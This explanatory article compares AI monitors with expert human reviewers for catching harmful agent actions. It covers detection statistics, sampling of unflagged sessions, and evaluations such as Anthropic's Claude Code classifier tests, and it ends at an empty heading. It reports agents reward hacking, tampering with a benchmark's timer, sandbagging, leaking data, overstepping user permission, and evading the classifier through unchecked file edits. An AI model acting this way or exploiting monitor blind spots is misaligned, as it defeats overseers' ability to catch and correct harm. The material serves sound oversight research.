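# Comparing AI monitors with expert human reviewers on cost and missed detections

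## What is compared, and the measures it needs

AI agents are language-model systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software. Organisations that use them need a way to notice when an agent does harm, such as by deleting a database or sending private data to an outsider. They can use a monitor, an automated system (often another language model) that reads the record of the agent's work and flags whatever it judges harmful. Or they can use expert reviewers, trained people who read the same record and make the same judgement.

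An AI monitor is cheap enough to run on every item. Expert reviewers are expected to miss less of what they read, but they cost far more per item, so an organisation that relies on them either pays heavily or leaves most items unread. The two options could be compared by total cost if every missed detection, meaning a harmful item that the reader did not flag, had a known monetary cost, but often it does not. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work on AI research inside the companies that build them. If such an agent pursued goals its developers did not intend, it could tamper with the training of later models. The damage might surface long afterwards, and it might also affect the public, which had no say in how the company reviews its agents.

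The volume of agent work has made this choice common. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. They also cite an agent at Meta that exposed user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Large AI developers already leave most of the reading to monitors. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual set-up, in which monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted and people look only at what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff review about 50 of them, according to company reports collected by Pistillo and colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues estimate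 that people see less than 0.01% of agent activity there.

Ordinary users face a similar choice. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each risky step, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced an automated check as the default on most subscription plans from August 2026, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps. Cost is another reason to automate oversight. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an employee of the software firm MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for language model usage.

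### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, and the agent does something harmful in 200 of them. A session is one task, from the first instruction to the agent's last action. The company and its numbers are invented.

Its monitor costs $0.05 a session, or $5,000 to read all of the month's sessions. Expert review costs $25 a session, or $2.5 million for the month. These prices cover only the reading, not the other costs of either method. The monitor flags 75% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, while the experts flag 90% and 2%. If each reads every session, the results for the month are as follows.

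| | Harmful (200) | Harmless (99,800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 150 caught | 998 false alarms | 1,148 |
| Monitor does not flag | 50 missed | 98,802 | 98,852 |
| Experts flag | 180 caught | 1,996 false alarms | 2,176 |
| Experts do not flag | 20 missed | 97,804 | 97,824 |

Each pair of rows is a two-by-two table, and the usual measures are all ratios calculated from its cells. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items the reader flags, 150 of 200 for the monitor and 180 of 200 for the experts. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of harmless items the reader leaves alone, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity, 1% for the monitor and 2% for the experts. In technical papers, sensitivity is often called the "true positive rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful,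 here 0.2%. Filling in the table requires knowing which 200 sessions were harmful, but a real company has only an imperfect reference standard, the judgement it treats as the truth.

A further ratio matters to whoever has to act on the flags, namely the share of them that are correct. Statisticians call it precision or positive predictive value. For the monitor it is 150 out of 1,148, or 13%. For the experts it is 180 out of 2,176, or 8%. The experts catch 30 more harmful sessions, and they raise 998 more false alarms in doing so. In general:

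correct-flag share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence dominates this formula when harm is rare. On a test set of 100,000 sessions, half of them harmful, the same monitor would raise 37,500 correct flags and 500 false alarms, so 98.7% of its flags would be correct, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The share of correct flags on a test set with a lot of harm is therefore a poor guide to the share staff will see in ordinary use.

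All these figures also depend on what counts as one item. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates the false-alarm rate for a whole task when a monitor has several chances to raise a false alarm. If the rate is p at each of n independent chances, the rate for the task is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 5% rate over ten chances becomes 40%. The invented monitor's 1% is a rate per session. If it were a rate per command, a harmless session of 20 commands would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 18,000 sessions a month instead of 998.

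### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. The monitor gets 150 harmful and 98,802 harmless sessions right, so its accuracy is 98.95%. The experts score 97.98%. A monitor that flagged nothing would miss every harmful session and score 99.8%.

Accuracy therefore ranks the three in the reverse of their order by harm caught. It gives every session the same weight, and harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so it almost entirely measures specificity. In this score, catching one more harmful session offsets only one more false alarm.

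Some papers on safety monitors instead use balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes its use in detecting robot failures. On this measure, the monitor that flags nothing drops to 50%, while the real monitor gets 87% and the experts 94%. These scores look more sensible, but balanced accuracy also fixes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. At a prevalence of 0.2%, one missed session lowers it as much as 499 false alarms do. The company didn't choose that ratio, which depends only on the make-up of the sample.

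Accuracy is still a common way to summarise a monitor's performance. *AutoRAS* (2026), a paper on building multi-agent systems, compares language models as monitors on 900 yes-or-no judgements about 100 task records, with human labels as the truth. GPT-4o-mini matched the labels 94.9% of the time for $0.31, and GPT-5.4 matched them 96.4% of the time for $4.89. The paper concludes that the cheaper model offers a good balance and that more expensive models bring only marginal gains. GPT-4o-mini made 46 errors and GPT-5.4 made 32. The saving looks sound if the 14 extra errors were false alarms, but it may not be if they were missed failures, and the accuracy figures don't show which they were. A monitor that never reported a failure would also score 94.9% if only 46 of the 900 labels were failures.

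### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Sensitivity and specificity describe a monitor at one setting. Many monitors score each item and flag those that score above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. The non-profit Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who handle the alerts or miss critical failures.

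Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a real monitor at two settings. The monitor screens an agent's actions before they run. Its fast first stage, which Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks what the first flags. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. On 99,800 harmless items, that would mean about 400 false alarms instead of about 8,500. The false-alarm rates are based on 10,000 real actions, but the miss rates are based on only 52, so one action changes them by about two percentage points. Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is a clear improvement for users who had no check at all, but arguably a loss for those who had been reading every request carefully.

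The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the start. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that the best threshold depends on prevalence and on how bad each kind of error is, so the curve alone is not enough to choose it.

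A threshold can also produce more false alarms on new cases than it was set to allow. Gao set thresholds on one group of cases to keep false alarms under 10%, but on new cases from the same benchmark, two of the main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

Human reviewers have thresholds too, but nobody can set them directly. A study usually records each person's yes-or-no decisions, which give a single point on the plot. *Docs are ROCs* (2020), a methods paper on comparing doctors with diagnostic AI, treats that point as reflecting the reader's aversion to risk, which varies between readers and even within one reader. It recommends fitting a summary curve through the points of many readers. An older approach is to collect confidence scores from each reader and draw a curve from those. Mallett and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*,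 found this unreliable for readers looking for lesions in bowel scans. The scores were so unevenly spread that each reader's curve summarised data from only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients, and the curves led to very different conclusions from those based on the readers' actual decisions.

The invented company's monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate and its experts have a 2% rate, so some of the experts' lead in sensitivity may come from flagging more readily. A fair comparison would set the monitor's threshold so that it also flags 2% of harmless sessions. If its sensitivity at that threshold is 80%, the experts still catch 20 more harmful sessions a month. If it is 92%, the monitor catches more than they do, at one five-hundredth of the price per session.

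### The area under the curve, and where it goes wrong

Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it (AUC or AUROC). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The area averages sensitivity over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and most of those rates are of no practical use. The company's staff could perhaps investigate a thousand false alarms a month, a rate of about 1%. The part of the curve up to that rate can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

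Suppose a vendor offers the company a second monitor. Its sensitivity is 40% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% at 10%. The company's present monitor has a sensitivity of 75% at 1% and, if its curve runs straight from there to the top right corner, about 77% at 10%. Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.94 for the new monitor and 0.87 for the old one. But at the 1% rate that the staff can handle, the new monitor catches 80 harmful sessions and the old one catches 150. The new monitor catches more only at higher rates, such as 10%, where it catches 190 but raises 9,980 false alarms.

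The two curves cross. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, a paper on blood tests, lists crossing curves and severe class imbalance as two cases in which AUC can mislead. Imbalance is a problem because AUC does not change with prevalence. As harmful sessions become rarer, the number of false alarms for each session caught goes up, but the AUC does not reflect this.

Gao found the same gap in monitors for agents. One monitor used a language model's internal activations, taken just after an agent took in a planted malicious instruction, to score how likely the agent was to carry it out. Its AUC over individual attempts was 0.92, but with the threshold set to keep false alarms under 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. This result is tentative because Gao had set 40 such cases in advance as the minimum for a firm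 conclusion, and because the AUC counts individual attempts while the detection figure counts groups of up to ten attempts. Two other tests in the same paper had more cases and a smaller gap. The best monitors in those tests had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases, respectively, with the same limit on false alarms.

A monitor with a higher AUC can still miss more at a given false-alarm setting. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts when a model will refuse a request, rewarding it only for performance at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell as well. The run was exploratory and used test data that Gao had already seen, and a version aimed at the 5% setting cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. This is weak evidence for the training method, but one example is enough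 to show that a higher AUC doesn't guarantee fewer missed detections.

The remedy is to compare monitors at a flag rate that the staff can handle. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) does this for detectors of false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task that it failed. When each method could flag 10% of the records for human review, a simple detector built on word statistics found 72% of the false successes, and the best language-model judge found 13%. At 5%, the figures were 51% and 6%. Half of the simple detector's flags at the 10% level were still false alarms. The hypothetical monitor flags 1,148 of 100,000 sessions, so a competing monitor's sensitivity should be measured at a flag rate of about 1.1%.

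## Measuring what the monitor misses

In the invented example, the monitor missed 50 harmful sessions, but a real company would not know that. Its staff would read the 1,148 flagged sessions, find 150 of them harmful, and leave the other 98,852 unread. If they calculated sensitivity from only the sessions they had read, they would get 150 out of 150, or 100%. They would get the same result for any monitor that caught at least one harmful session, however many others it missed.

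Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom agree to a biopsy, and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so their 5 cancers scale up to about 50 among all 400. Similarly, the 50 cancers found in the 75 biopsied patients with an abnormal scan scale up to about 67 among all 100. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

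The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 because they had other symptoms, scaling up overestimates the misses. The result also depends on very few people. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% with two cancers among the 40, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, and calculated that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

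*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no number of labels on flagged items can put a useful limit on how many harmful items the filter let through. To measure what its monitor misses, the company has to create harmful sessions of its own or look for them among the unflagged ones.

### Planted cases

The most direct way to get sessions that are certainly harmful is to stage them. The company could stage 200, run the monitor over them at five cents each and count the misses. If each session costs $100 to build and check (an assumed figure), the test costs about $20,000. If the monitor misses 50 of the 200, its miss rate on similar sessions is probably between 20% and 31%. Staff can only stage the kinds of harm they have thought of, so this rate may not apply to other kinds.

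METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it built MALT, a set of 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks. METR wanted examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well, and of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms. To find natural examples, its staff looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had a model classify some of the records. They reviewed every case of reward hacking by hand before including it. They found 103 examples of reward hacking but none of the most severe kinds of sandbagging.

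METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often mentioned this instruction in its reasoning, which would have given the answer away, so METR had another model delete those remarks. The set contains 1,505 prompted runs. METR warns that many of them are obvious and that a capable agent might sandbag in ways no single record would reveal, so monitors may do worse in real use than on MALT.

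The harmless records had a labelling problem too. Reviewers confirmed 1,014, and METR presumed that another 8,229 were harmless because nothing had turned up in them. It estimates that 6% of those presumed labels are wrong, or about 490 records, which is more than twice the number of natural examples of bad behaviour in the whole set. METR reports monitor results only for records that people reviewed. At a 5% false alarm rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Even for the natural cases, these figures cover only reward hacking that METR's searches could find, so the 103 probably exclude cases where an agent cheated without an odd score or a telltale word.

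### Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions

Planted cases cannot show how much harm the monitor misses in the company's own sessions. To estimate that, experts can read a random sample of the unflagged sessions, and the company can scale up what they find. The difficulty is that only one unflagged session in 1,977 is harmful. The chance that n randomly chosen sessions include at least one miss is approximately

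1 − (1 − 50/98,852)^n

The chance of sampling at least one missed session reaches 95% at n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 50/98,852), or about 5,900 readings. At $25 each, they cost about $148,000, almost 30 times the monitor's bill for the month. The experts would still have to recognise the missed session when they read it.

A sample of that size contains three misses on average. If it contains exactly three and the experts spot them all, the company correctly estimates 50 misses and a sensitivity of 75%, since each sampled session represents about 17 sessions. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 147 misses in the month, so sensitivity could be as low as 51% or as high as 94%. After spending $148,000, the company still would not know whether the monitor catches more or less than the experts' 90%.

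The company cannot avoid this cost by choosing sessions more cleverly unless it makes some assumption about where the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out m misses among N unflagged items, auditors must read on the order of N/m items, even if they use what they have read to choose what to read next. To show that there were fewer than 10 misses, the company's experts would have to read about 25,600 sessions and find no misses, at a cost of $640,000. The guarantee also requires the company to settle on the monitor and its threshold before anyone looks at the sample. If staff adjust the threshold to catch the misses they have just found, they need a new sample to measure the result.

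Lawyers have long faced this problem because they use software to pick out relevant documents from large collections. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample of that size estimates the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence. For the company, two percentage points would be 1,977 sessions, 40 times the actual number of misses. A sample of 2,399 sessions would contain no misses about 30% of the time. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) likewise argues that such samples may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

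Small samples can even make a monitor look better. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own system and report a single estimate have an incentive to sample less, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss. If the company's experts read only 500 unflagged sessions, they have a 78% chance of finding no misses, and the company can then report a sensitivity of 100%. A confidence interval would show how uncertain that estimate is, since finding no misses in 500 sessions is consistent with about 590 misses in the month, which would mean a sensitivity of only 20%.

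A monitor can also miss a large share of harmful sessions even when the rate of misses among unflagged sessions is low. If the company proved that fewer than one unflagged session in 1,000 is harmful, there could still be 98 misses. With 150 harmful sessions caught, sensitivity could then be 60%.

### Sampling by monitor score

If experts draw sessions at random from the whole month, they spend almost all their time on harmless ones. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how this affects an estimate of sensitivity. The number of readings needed is

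S(1 − S) ÷ (w² × prevalence)

where S is the sensitivity and w is the acceptable standard error. To estimate a sensitivity of 75% to within ten percentage points either way, w has to be about 0.05. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that takes 37,500 readings, or almost $940,000. If harm were half as common, it would take twice as many.

Marchant and Rubinstein's remedy is to sample suspicious sessions more often and then correct for the oversampling. A session that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero, so experts can read a large share of the high-scoring sessions and a small share of the rest. The estimate then weights each miss they find by the number of sessions it represents. Marchant and Rubinstein also update the sampling plan after each batch, using the labels collected so far. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven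 tests.

Suppose that 40 of the company's 50 misses are among the 5,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. Experts read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 93,852, for $50,000 in all. They find about eight misses in the high-scoring group, and since they read one in five of those sessions, they estimate that the group contains 40. A simple random sample of 2,000 unflagged sessions would contain about one miss.

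This method can fail in the low-scoring group. Experts have a 90% chance of finding none of the 10 misses there, in which case the estimate stays at about 40. If they find one, it counts as 94 misses, and the estimate jumps to about 134. The estimate is right on average over many months, but in any one month it is probably a little too low and occasionally far too high.

Monitors can give obvious harm a very low suspicion score. METR describes an agent that was asked to speed up a program and instead tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, a language model called o4-mini, scored this record 0 out of 10 for suspicion. METR also found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes. With such a monitor, most unflagged sessions would have the same score, so the scores would give experts little help in choosing which ones to sample.

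Text similarity may be a better guide to sampling in that case. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses it to decide which items to sample more often for the opposite problem, counting rare false alarms. The company could likewise sample more of the unflagged sessions that resemble past incidents, whatever score the monitor gave them.

### Later incidents

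People discover some misses without searching for them, such as when a customer complains or an engineer notices that a database table is missing. Recording these incidents takes little effort, and each one shows that the monitor can miss that kind of harm. For example, METR staff found a few obvious cases of reward hacking by other methods and learned that their monitors had failed to flag them.

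Incidents are a poor basis for a miss rate, though, because some harm goes unnoticed, such as data copied to an outsider who keeps quiet about it. The company would count every miss that never surfaced as a harmless session. If 5 of the 50 missed sessions led to a visible incident within a year, the company would calculate a sensitivity of 150 out of 155, or 97%.

Medical studies have the same weakness when they rely on later symptoms to reveal missed cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot during follow-up. When negative results get a weaker check than positive ones, both sensitivity and specificity come out too high.

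### Estimating misses from the overlap of two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many harmful sessions two detectors have both missed. If one detector finds a harmful sessions, the other finds b, and c sessions appear in both lists, the estimated total is

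a × b ÷ c

Suppose the company adds a second detector that finds 100 of the 200 harmful sessions. If the two detectors miss sessions for unrelated reasons, the monitor will have caught 75% of those 100, so 75 sessions appear in both lists. The estimated total is 150 × 100 ÷ 75 = 200, which is correct. Together, the detectors have found 175 different sessions, so 25 remain undetected.

Experts have to confirm each flag, since false alarms would distort the counts. If the second detector also wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, checking both sets of flags costs at most $56,000, far less than a useful random sample would cost.

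The saving depends on the detectors being independent, and they seldom are. Two language models may both catch crude harm and miss subtle harm. If 90 sessions appeared in both lists instead of 75, the estimated total would be 167. The company would believe that 7 harmful sessions remained unseen when there were actually 40, and it would estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 90% instead of 75%. More data from the same two detectors would not reveal the mistake. It is better to pair a language-model monitor with a detector that works differently, such as a nightly check for missing records.

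*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document review, to estimate how many relevant documents the reviewers have yet to find. It tests two stopping rules, one based on the best estimate and a more cautious one based on the 95% interval, and both worked well in simulations. The cautious rule is the better model for a company deciding how much undetected harm it can tolerate, although an interval does not correct for detectors that tend to miss the same cases.

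### When the experts are the standard

Most of these methods rely on experts to say which sessions are harmful, and experts make mistakes too. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a paper on prostate cancer screening, notes that researchers assume a reference standard is perfect or nearly perfect, when it is often just the best test available.

When harm is rare, treating every session the experts flag as harmful can badly distort the monitor's measured sensitivity. Suppose the company's experts read all 100,000 sessions and flag 2,176, of which 1,996 are harmless. If the monitor's errors are unrelated to theirs, it flags only 155 of those 2,176 sessions, so its sensitivity appears to be 7%.

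A perfect monitor would hardly score better. It would flag only the 200 harmful sessions and match the experts on 180 of them, for an apparent sensitivity of 8%. Its other 20 flags would be correct but count as false alarms. No monitor can score above the experts under this rule, because the experts are scored against their own labels and always get 100%.

The same error distorts the estimate from the random sample of 5,900 unflagged sessions. The experts would flag about 3 real misses and 118 harmless sessions. Scaling up those 121 flags would give an estimate of about 2,000 misses in a month that had 50.

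The usual remedy is independent adjudication, in which another reader, who does not know which side raised the flag, judges every session on which the monitor and the experts disagree. In the full comparison, judging these 3,014 sessions costs $75,000 at the ordinary expert rate. If the adjudicator is always right, the monitor's measured sensitivity rises from 7% to 79% and the experts' falls from 100% to 93%. The true figures are 75% and 90%. The remaining error comes from sessions on which both sides agree but are wrong: 20 harmless sessions that both flagged and 5 harmful sessions that both missed. The adjudicator could also check the sessions that both flagged at little cost, but the 5 that both missed stay hidden. More than 5 stay hidden if the monitor and the experts have the same blind spots.

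Adjudicating the random sample takes much less work, because only the 121 flagged sessions need another review. But an adjudicator who makes errors at the ordinary expert rate would still wrongly confirm about 2 of the 118 false alarms, almost as many as there are real misses. The adjudicator therefore needs better evidence than the first readers had, such as the state of the files after the session or the user's account of what the agent was allowed to do.

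Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, consider the lack of reliable ground truth the key difficulty in measuring monitors. They built a test set of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same request, and tried to make the labels as certain as possible. For unsafe behaviour, they reused existing pairs, such as secure and insecure programs for the same task. For sycophancy, where a model gives in to a hint or to social pressure, they kept only cases in which the model answered correctly without a misleading hint and incorrectly with one. For specification gaming, where a model appears to succeed by exploiting a flaw in the task, two experts reviewed each response independently, and the label counted only if both agreed.

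This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases on which experts disagree. Monitors may well find those cases hard too, so the miss rate measured on the remaining cases is likely to be lower than the rate in ordinary use. Even on clear cases, the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested as monitors had miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Unsafe behaviour was the easiest to catch, while miss rates for sycophancy were high. If most language models are weak at detecting the same kind of harm, adding a second one as an independent detector will not reveal that weakness.

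### Anthropic's test of its action classifier

In March 2026 Anthropic published figures for the monitor that screens Claude Code's actions. The evaluation used three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | Fast first stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

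An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It generated the 1,000 leaks artificially. They include passwords hidden in web addresses and code sent to untrusted servers, and many are disguised.

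Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

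The 17% stands for about 9 misses in 52 cases. A 95% confidence interval contains the true rates that fit the observed one. If the true rate is p, the rate in a sample of 52 has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ 52), and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The observed rate is 9/52, or 0.173, so the ends of the interval are the two values of p that satisfy

|0.173 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 52)

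The classifier might miss as few as 9.4% of such actions or as many as 29.7%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 220 cases. A non-inferiority trial, which is meant to show that a monitor is not meaningfully worse than experts, also needs enough harmful cases.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the 17% estimate could be too low for other reasons. The test set includes only actions that someone noticed, so it omits harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same set to tune the first stage and compare designs, and a system usually does better on cases that guided its design than on new ones. The 52 cases also don't show how many of these actions a person would have caught, which Anthropic examined later in a study of 1,053 testers.

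The estimate for synthetic leaks is more precise, as 57 misses in 1,000 cases give an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. This doesn't overlap with the interval for the real cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets also differ in the kind of harm. Artificial cases may be easier to catch, or data leaks may be easier to recognise than actions that depend on what a user meant, and the test can't separate these explanations.

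### How the mix of cases changes the answer

A monitor's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates for different kinds of harm, weighted by how common each kind is. Anthropic's figures would imply that the same classifier misses about 11% of a company's harmful actions if half are overeager and half are leaks, but about 16% if nine in ten are overeager and the rest are leaks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%), much higher than Anthropic's 17%. They gave the agent tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. They attribute the gap to this different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. If one in five of a company's harmful actions resembled those in this test and the rest resembled Anthropic's overeager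 cases, the overall miss rate would be about 30%.

Part of the gap arose because the classifier didn't check every action. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 37% were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without sending them to the classifier. Agents sometimes used such edits to get the same result as a command that the classifier would have checked. A company measuring what its monitor misses therefore has to include the actions that the monitor never checks. Ji and colleagues found that even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

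Training a monitor can widen the differences in its miss rates between kinds of harm. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in programming tasks rose to 86%. If the invented company bought that monitor and tested it only on planted examples of insecure code, it would measure a sensitivity of 100%. To calculate the monitor's sensitivity on its own sessions, the company would need a separate miss rate for each kind of harm and an estimate of how often each occurs. It could not base that estimate on the monitor's own flags, because the kinds of harm the monitor misses most would look rare.

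## Measuring how much expert reviewers miss

The invented company assumes its experts catch 90% of the harmful sessions they read. It has to test that figure as carefully as the monitor's 75%, because the gap between the two is its main reason to pay $25 a session for expert review instead of five cents for the monitor.

The test has to match the experts' job in the sessions used, the time allowed, the share that are harmful and the number each expert reads in a day. An easier test would overstate how much they catch, for example if the company gave them 100 sessions, told them that about half were harmful and set no time limit. In the actual job, an expert who reads 30 sessions a day meets a harmful one about once every 17 working days, has perhaps 15 minutes for it, and may have already read 29 harmless sessions that day. These conditions can affect what a person notices, but they don't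 affect a monitor that scores each session separately. The experts and the monitor also need the same evidence. If experts can open the changed files while the monitor sees only the agent's commands, the test partly measures the difference in access.

### Judging the same sessions

In a paired design, the monitor and the experts judge the same sessions, so neither can get an easier set. Suppose the company stages 200 harmful sessions and both read all of them. If their errors are unrelated, the results are as follows.

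| | Experts catch | Experts miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Monitor misses | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Sessions that both sides caught or both missed don't affect the difference between their totals. The experts' lead of 30 therefore comes entirely from the 60 sessions that only one side caught, of which the experts caught 45 and missed 15.

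McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a split. If both sides were equally good at catching harm, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and 60 disagreements would split roughly 30 to 30. If the two counts are b and c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

For the company, the statistic is 30² ÷ 60, or 15. If the readers were equally good, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 15 is strong evidence that the experts catch more of these staged sessions.

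Pairing helps most when the monitor and the experts find the same sessions hard. Suppose both had caught 145, the monitor alone 5 and the experts alone 35. The totals would still be 150 and 180, so they alone couldn't show the difference, but disagreements would fall to 40 and the statistic would rise to 22.5. The experts would also be less useful as a second check, since they would find 35 of the monitor's 50 misses instead of 45.

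The company also needs to run the test on harmless sessions, to compare false alarms.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a paired comparison of people and a monitor, the Claude Code action classifier from the March evaluation. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused the commands an agent asked to run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

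The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers blocked and how many only the classifier blocked. The number blocked by both and the number blocked by neither follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
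| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The 806 disagreements split 800 to 6, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 782. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. Requiring commands to pass both would have blocked 943, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so commands that got past the classifier seem to have looked harmless to people too.

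Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, that would explain part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomized the command's position.

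It also doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If many testers saw the same few, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate cases. Software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that constant approval requests wear people down, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

### What the testers' result applies to

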